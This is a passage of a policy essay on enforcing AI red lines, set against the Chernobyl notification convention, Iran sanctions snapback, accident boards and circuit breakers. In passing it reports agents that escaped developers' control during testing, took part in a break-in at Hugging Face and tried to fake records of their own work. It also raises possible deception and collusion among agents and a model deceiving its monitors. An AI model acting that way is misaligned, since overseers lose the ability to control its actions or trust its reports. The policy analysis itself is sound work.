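Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) finds that attempts to conquer whole countries became rare, but states kept seizing small areas and then trying to avoid a war over them. Each seizure is too small to justify a war, but several can add up to a large loss.

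The Beijing line on self-improvement has a similar loophole, because it applies only when a system acts without human approval and assistance. A laboratory could have a researcher approve every change its AI makes, then approve changes in batches of a hundred, and finally approve each week's changes with a single click. No single step would obviously violate the line, but by the end the human would be contributing almost nothing. A better line would specify what a reviewer has to examine, or cap the share of changes that nobody has read.

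### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Shared fear of a catastrophe might help enforce red lines, but only if countries know roughly where the danger begins. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost 10 cents each and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid all ten members 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The students could propose a target and make nonbinding pledges beforehand.

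A group can reach the threshold of 150 chips if each member contributes all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which costs each member €6. If the other nine do this, a member who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Groups also largely cooperated when they knew the threshold but not the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20.

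In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each member. Together with the usual 5 cents, that meant an expensive chip returned 20 cents to its owner, who paid €1 for it. The chip was still worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone wanted the others to contribute. Cooperation collapsed, and most groups gave so little that they were certain, or nearly certain, to lose the money.

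The threshold doesn't have to be known exactly. If the range is *w* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth contributing for its owner's sake when

15/*w* + 0.05 > 1

which means a range narrower than about 16 chips, such as 143 to 157. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width in a 2014 experiment and found a dividing line of this kind. Groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small and almost never did when it was large. Better measurement might therefore achieve little for years and then suddenly make cooperation much easier.

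Unlike students with a few euros at stake, governments can punish one another and negotiate for years, and some have much more to lose than others. But the incentive is the same, and estimates of when AI becomes dangerous differ by far more than the 10% or so that separated success from failure here. Writing an exact number into a treaty doesn't remove this uncertainty. A state that goes slightly over the number has probably raised the risk only slightly, so any penalty must come from the other parties.

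### Early notification after Chernobyl

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government didn't tell its neighbours. Two days later, radiation set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff at first suspected their own reactor. When Swedish diplomats questioned Soviet officials, the officials denied knowing of any accident. The Soviet government announced it that evening in a few sentences.

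Negotiators drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that summer. States began signing it in Vienna on September 26, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later. The Soviet Union joined that year.

The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety. The state concerned must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), giving the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then send what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its protective measures, and keep this information up to date. Every party must name a contact point, and the IAEA must have one that is available around the clock.

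This duty can begin before anyone is hurt, unlike California's first three categories of critical safety incident. It covers only what other countries need to know to protect themselves, so a government can comply without revealing reactor designs or accepting blame. An AI convention could similarly require a state to report what a runaway agent is attacking and how to block it, but not how the developer trained the model. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the nuclear powers said they would report them voluntarily. Governments would probably want a similar exception for military AI.

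The convention's weakness is that the state where the accident happened decides whether it meets the definition, and there is no penalty for silence. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source and no country reported an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia might have argued that it had no duty to report. In both cases other countries learned of the release from their own instruments. The convention works partly because governments can expect their neighbours to find out about a large accident even if they don't report it.

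### A response that one objector could not block

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran addressed how states would respond if a red line was crossed. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, including a stockpile of at most 300 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%, and in return the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions.

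Resolution 2231 solved this with a mechanism that became known as snapback, which let a veto restore sanctions instead of blocking them. Any participant in the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, all the earlier sanctions automatically returned. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so France or Britain could restore the sanctions alone, even if Russia and China both objected.

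The first attempt to use snapback failed. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, arguing that the Security Council resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed. An agreement with an automatic response therefore needs to specify whether a party that leaves keeps the right to trigger it.

France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on August 28, 2025, 51 days before the option expired. On September 19, only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. The sanctions returned on September 27, New York time, as Resolution 2231 prescribed.

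Iran still did not return to the agreement's limits. It rejected the sanctions as unlawful, as did Russia and China, and China is the main buyer of Iran's oil. The IAEA estimated that Iran had already built up about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had been exceeding the limits since 2019, after the American withdrawal, but the Europeans waited six years to trigger snapback because they hoped to save the agreement, and snapback would have ended what was left of it.

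Snapback removed the veto, but a state still had to decide that using it was better than waiting. Waiting is more attractive when the only available response is severe. Smaller responses, each tied to a particular breach, might have been used much earlier, though Iran could also have decided to accept them and continue the breaches.

### Why AI is harder

The nuclear agreements relied on quantities that inspectors could measure in agreed units. Two laboratories testing the same uranium sample should get nearly the same answer, but two teams testing the same AI model may not, because the result depends on how hard they try, as it did for Larkfield's imaginary model. A treaty would have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget as well as the score, and each government would have a reason to prefer weak tests for its own companies.

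Software is also easier to hide. Copying a model leaves the original in place, and the copy fits on ordinary storage devices and emits no radiation that another country could detect. The data centres that train frontier models are much easier to spot because they need large buildings, huge amounts of electricity and chips from a handful of suppliers. Monitoring them could reveal a large training run or the growth in computing power that Wagman would treat as a warning sign. It would reveal much less about what a company had trained, or whether a finished model was running somewhere else.

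AI capability may also grow too fast for treaty negotiations to keep up. If it doubles every three months, it grows by about a quarter in the 30 days that snapback allowed the Security Council, and about threefold in the five months between the Chernobyl explosion and the signing of the convention. The Iran agreement took roughly 20 months to negotiate after an interim deal in November 2013, long enough for a hundredfold increase. A treaty that wrote today's tests into its main text could be obsolete before it entered into force. Governments could instead put the duties to notify and respond in the main text, and the tests and scores in a technical annex that a smaller body can revise without another ratification.

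## Who investigates, and what follows a trigger

A treaty on AI incidents would depend on each country's own officials to find out what happened and make the developer respond, as domestic reporting laws already do. When a report arrives, officials have to judge how urgent it is, preserve the evidence and investigate. They may also need to impose interim measures to limit the danger. Afterwards, someone has to publish the findings and check that the developer has corrected the fault. American law divides these powers among several offices and doesn't assign some of them to anyone.

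| Step | California | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Cal OES | AI Office | No office with this job |
| Preserving evidence | No specific duty in SB 53; attorney general can demand records | AI Office can demand documents | Ordinary subpoena powers |
| Investigation | Attorney general | AI Office | Federal Trade Commission, according to press reports |
| Interim measures | A court, if the attorney general asks | AI Office, for models on the market | Commerce Department, through export controls |
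| Findings | Anonymised yearly summary; court judgments | No duty to publish incident reports | No duty to publish |
| Correction | A court order | AI Office | Voluntary audits |

### Sorting reports and keeping evidence

In California, Cal OES triages the reports, and its reporting portal is on the page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. A cybersecurity centre should understand a break-in, but a model that deceives its own monitors is further from its usual work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list triage among the design choices California faces in implementing the law. One of these researchers has since joined Cal OES, so the office has at least one specialist in frontier AI policy.

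Suppose Cal OES receives 1,000 reports in a year, mostly from the public, and ten of them describe something serious. A reviewer who recognises 90% of the serious reports and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag nine serious reports and 99 others, and miss one serious report. The office would then have to look closely at 108 cases.

Follow-up questions would help, but the California Legislature gave Cal OES no express power to demand answers. The law also sets no deadline for passing a serious report to an office that has that power.

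Meanwhile, the logs of an incident may be deleted before investigators request them. SB 53 requires companies to keep material redacted from published documents for five years, but this rule doesn't cover incident logs. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, and California served its subpoena 71 days later. If a company routinely deleted its agents' logs after 60 days, the most important logs would have been gone before the subpoena arrived, unless its lawyers had expected a lawsuit and stopped the deletion. Lawyers have less reason to expect a lawsuit after a near miss.

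US airlines must preserve wreckage and recordings after an accident until investigators collect them, but evidence can still be lost. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder after landing. The recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, so it overwrote the audio of the accident.

After an AI incident, the developer would need to keep the exact version of the model, the logs, the tools the model used and, if the incident happened in a test, the scorer. Investigators could then run the same task hundreds of times to see how often the model misbehaved, which nobody can do with a crashed aircraft. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which costs roughly $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Security is a bigger problem than storage, because each saved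 copy is another that somebody could steal.

### California's case against OpenAI

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has the powers that Cal OES lacks. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), his office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September. It served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on September 30. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was also likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

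On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it tested them in secure sandboxes under constant oversight.

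Neither legal basis requires a "critical safety incident", so Cal OES's view that the break-in fell below SB 53's threshold doesn't defeat the case. SB 53 also expressly preserves remedies under other laws.

A typical public nuisance is a polluted river or a blocked road, but states have stretched the idea to cover dangerous products. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing the danger. They later settled for $305 million. Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a similar argument against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. Bonta's emphasis on what OpenAI knew fits the California precedent, but applying that precedent to AI testing is new, and the outcome is hard to predict.

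The fines sought in California's lawsuit against OpenAI matter little. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI has acknowledged to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost far more.

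The complaint contrasts the more than 80 incidents with the 27 that OpenAI had disclosed publicly, so the public list covered at most about a third of them. The gap became known only because an official with legal powers asked. However, the two counts may use different definitions, and many of the undisclosed incidents may be trivial.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. His objection to OpenAI being singled out has some force, since Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed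 intrusions by their models. But it doesn't answer the state's allegation, which no court has tested, that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

A lawsuit is a slow way to make a developer change course. Bonta filed his 118 days after OpenAI announced its role, and any final order could be years away, though he could ask the court for a temporary one sooner. The case also differs from a red line because OpenAI could not have known in advance exactly which testing practices would count as a nuisance.

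### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has a fuller set of powers. According to Wilson Sonsini, it has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a provider to reduce risks. In serious cases it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider for refusing access or supplying inaccurate information, without first proving that the model broke the rules.

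The powers have gaps. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Withdrawing a model from the market also does nothing about a prototype that was never on it, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

Staffing is a more immediate problem. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people. They cover four kinds of risk: biological attacks, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. With five major developers to watch, the unit has fewer than two people for each risk at each developer. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

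Before August, the office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The new powers should make this easier, but the office prefers to start with informal dialogue and does not appear to have announced a formal request to any frontier developer. If it has made one in private, outsiders can't judge whether the developer cooperated.

### An inquiry by invitation

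The most informative outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in had no legal powers. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues work on its premises for six days in total. They found things that no regulator had, such as the agents' attempts to fake records of their own work. Some of the findings were unflattering to OpenAI, which is a good sign that the investigators reached their own conclusions.

The three investigators had only six days on site. Even at eight hours a day each, that gave them 144 hours in total, or about seven minutes for each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. The inquiry covered June 26 to July 13, so it left out the first notes in May.

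OpenAI could also redact the report before publication. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. That statement is useful but covers only what they saw and wrote down. An invited investigator can't know what the company chose not to show, and a company that dislikes the result can decline to invite anyone next time.

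METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The investigators would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts.

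The check on planned fixes would have been valuable in early July, before OpenAI restarted its tests with repairs that soon failed.

### What an accident board would add

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The board tries to find the cause of an accident and prevent another one, and does not decide who should pay or go to prison. Nobody may use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though litigants can find other ways to introduce the facts its staff collect.

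The board can compel companies to hand over evidence, but it also relies on their expertise. Manufacturers and airlines join an investigation as "parties" and supply engineers, while lawyers and insurers cannot take part. The board controls what becomes public during an investigation. After Boeing discussed the Alaska Airlines investigation with journalists in June 2024, the board cut off the company's access to information from the inquiry.

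| | METR's inquiry | California attorney general | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | OpenAI's permission | Subpoena | Legal right |
| Purpose | Explain the agents' behaviour | Enforce the law | Find the cause and prevent a repeat |
| Control of publication | OpenAI could redact | State and court | The board |
| Power to order changes | None | Through a court | None; it makes recommendations |

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives some support for separating investigations that seek lessons from those that assign blame. The company gave METR's team days of access to its premises but, by Bonta's account, gave his office little beyond what it had already published. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI could redact METR's report and METR could not sue. Companies might cooperate less with an accident board than OpenAI did with METR, since they would have less control. But the board's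 findings would be harder to use against them than anything they gave a prosecutor.

An accident board works too slowly to deal with a danger that is still present, so in aviation the regulator does that. The day after the Alaska Airlines panel blew out, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 similar aircraft. The NTSB published preliminary facts about a month later and took more than 17 months to reach its final conclusions. An AI board would need a similar regulator with the power to suspend a model during the investigation. It would also need investigators who could read training code, and most of those people work for the companies it would investigate.

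### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach instead. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation. The companies promised to adopt robust internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess those controls, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

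The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's text says only that turning the steps into law over time may make sense.

It originally had no deadlines either. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. By December 31, each company must hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

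An auditor could improve on a one-off inquiry because it can return every year and compare its findings. Its value depends largely on whether it can see raw logs and report problems to anyone outside the company. The company hires the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that contributed to the failure of Enron's auditors in 2001. Congress responded to that failure by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, but the accord has no equivalent body.

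The promises could still gain some legal force. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's public assurances about safety, and SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that advertised an independent audit and then hid the auditor's findings could face a claim on either ground.

### Nineteen days in June

The government can move much faster. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. The October Lawfare analysis that describes the episode argues that the administration now has a licensing system in practice, although the June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

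As an interim measure, this was quicker than anything California or the EU has done, but it was close to useless as a red line because the government had not published the condition that would trigger it. Other developers could not tell which ability or failure to avoid, and Anthropic could not have prepared the required safeguards in advance. Export controls also suit this purpose poorly, because running a dangerous model inside an American laboratory may not involve any transfer abroad.

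### Automatic responses and discretion

Stock exchanges have long used automatic responses. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. They halted trading four times in March 2020. Traders knew the rules beforehand, and no official had to decide whether investors were panicking.

China introduced its own stock market circuit breaker on January 4, 2016, with a 15-minute halt at 5% and a halt for the rest of the day at 7%. As the market approached the 7% threshold, investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices down further. Regulators suspended the rule after four days.

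An automatic response to an AI trigger has similar strengths and weaknesses. Suppose an alarm goes off 20 times a year and the danger is real in two of those cases. Officials need three days to check each alarm. Pausing a model costs its developer $5 million a day, and leaving a real danger in place costs the public $100 million a day.

| Response | What goes wrong in a year | Avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|
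| Officials decide before any pause | Two real dangers continue for three days | $600 million |
| Automatic 30-day pause | 18 needless pauses of 30 days | $2.7 billion |
| Automatic three-day pause, then officials decide | 18 needless pauses of three days | $270 million |

The short automatic pause works best here because it covers only the time officials need to decide. If a real danger cost less than $45 million a day, it would be cheaper to let officials decide before any pause. The calculation assumes that officials judge correctly after three days, which requires staff most of these offices don't have.

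Automatic rules are also more credible. A developer can't expect to talk an official out of a pause that has already begun, and the official doesn't have to choose to confront the developer. The UN's snapback of sanctions on Iran worked on the same principle, although a state still had to trigger it.

Automatic penalties can discourage reporting. If Larkfield knows that telling Cal OES about a near miss will shut down its best model for a month, it has a strong reason to keep looking for an innocent explanation. A rival could also try to set off a pause with a false report. The automatic response should therefore be limited to steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as preserving the logs and cutting the model's internet access. It should also depend on facts that a third party can check. Officials would decide on anything more severe.

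A pause also works only if the developer can carry it out. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down any model that cost at least $100 million to train.

### Political use of disclosures

An official who can stop a model can also use that power against a company for political reasons. Confidential reports make this easier. An official who learned from such a report that Larkfield was about to release a powerful model could warn a friendlier rival, or threaten to suspend the model unless Larkfield helped with surveillance.

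Tax law offers a precedent. In September 1972 President Richard Nixon's lawyer gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a list of hundreds of people connected with Nixon's election opponent and asked the agency to investigate them. The IRS head refused, but no law clearly protected him. Congress made tax returns confidential by default in 1976, and in 1998 it barred the president and White House staff from requesting an audit of any particular taxpayer. AI laws could similarly forbid elected leaders to request action against a named developer. SB 53's rules on sharing incident reports don't mention political misuse, and they allow reports to be shared with the governor.

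Nothing published shows that the June action against Anthropic was political. But Rugaber and colleagues describe Amodei as one of the most outspoken advocates of slowing AI development, and without a published trigger, Anthropic's critics and defenders can each assume the worst. Bonta, California's attorney general, is also an elected politician, but he has to persuade a judge before OpenAI must change anything.

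Time limits would restrict this kind of abuse without slowing emergency action much. If an emergency restriction lapsed after 14 days unless officials renewed it with written reasons, the June order would have expired on June 26 or officials would have had to explain why they were extending it. Some evidence, such as a new method of attack, may be too dangerous to publish. Officials could put it in a classified annex and still publicly name the kind of ability that worried them.

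An appeal must be quick to be useful, because a developer that wins after a year in court has already been held back for that year. A standing panel of judges and technical experts with security clearance could hear a case within days. It should ask whether any rival's model met the same condition and, if so, why officials took no action against it.
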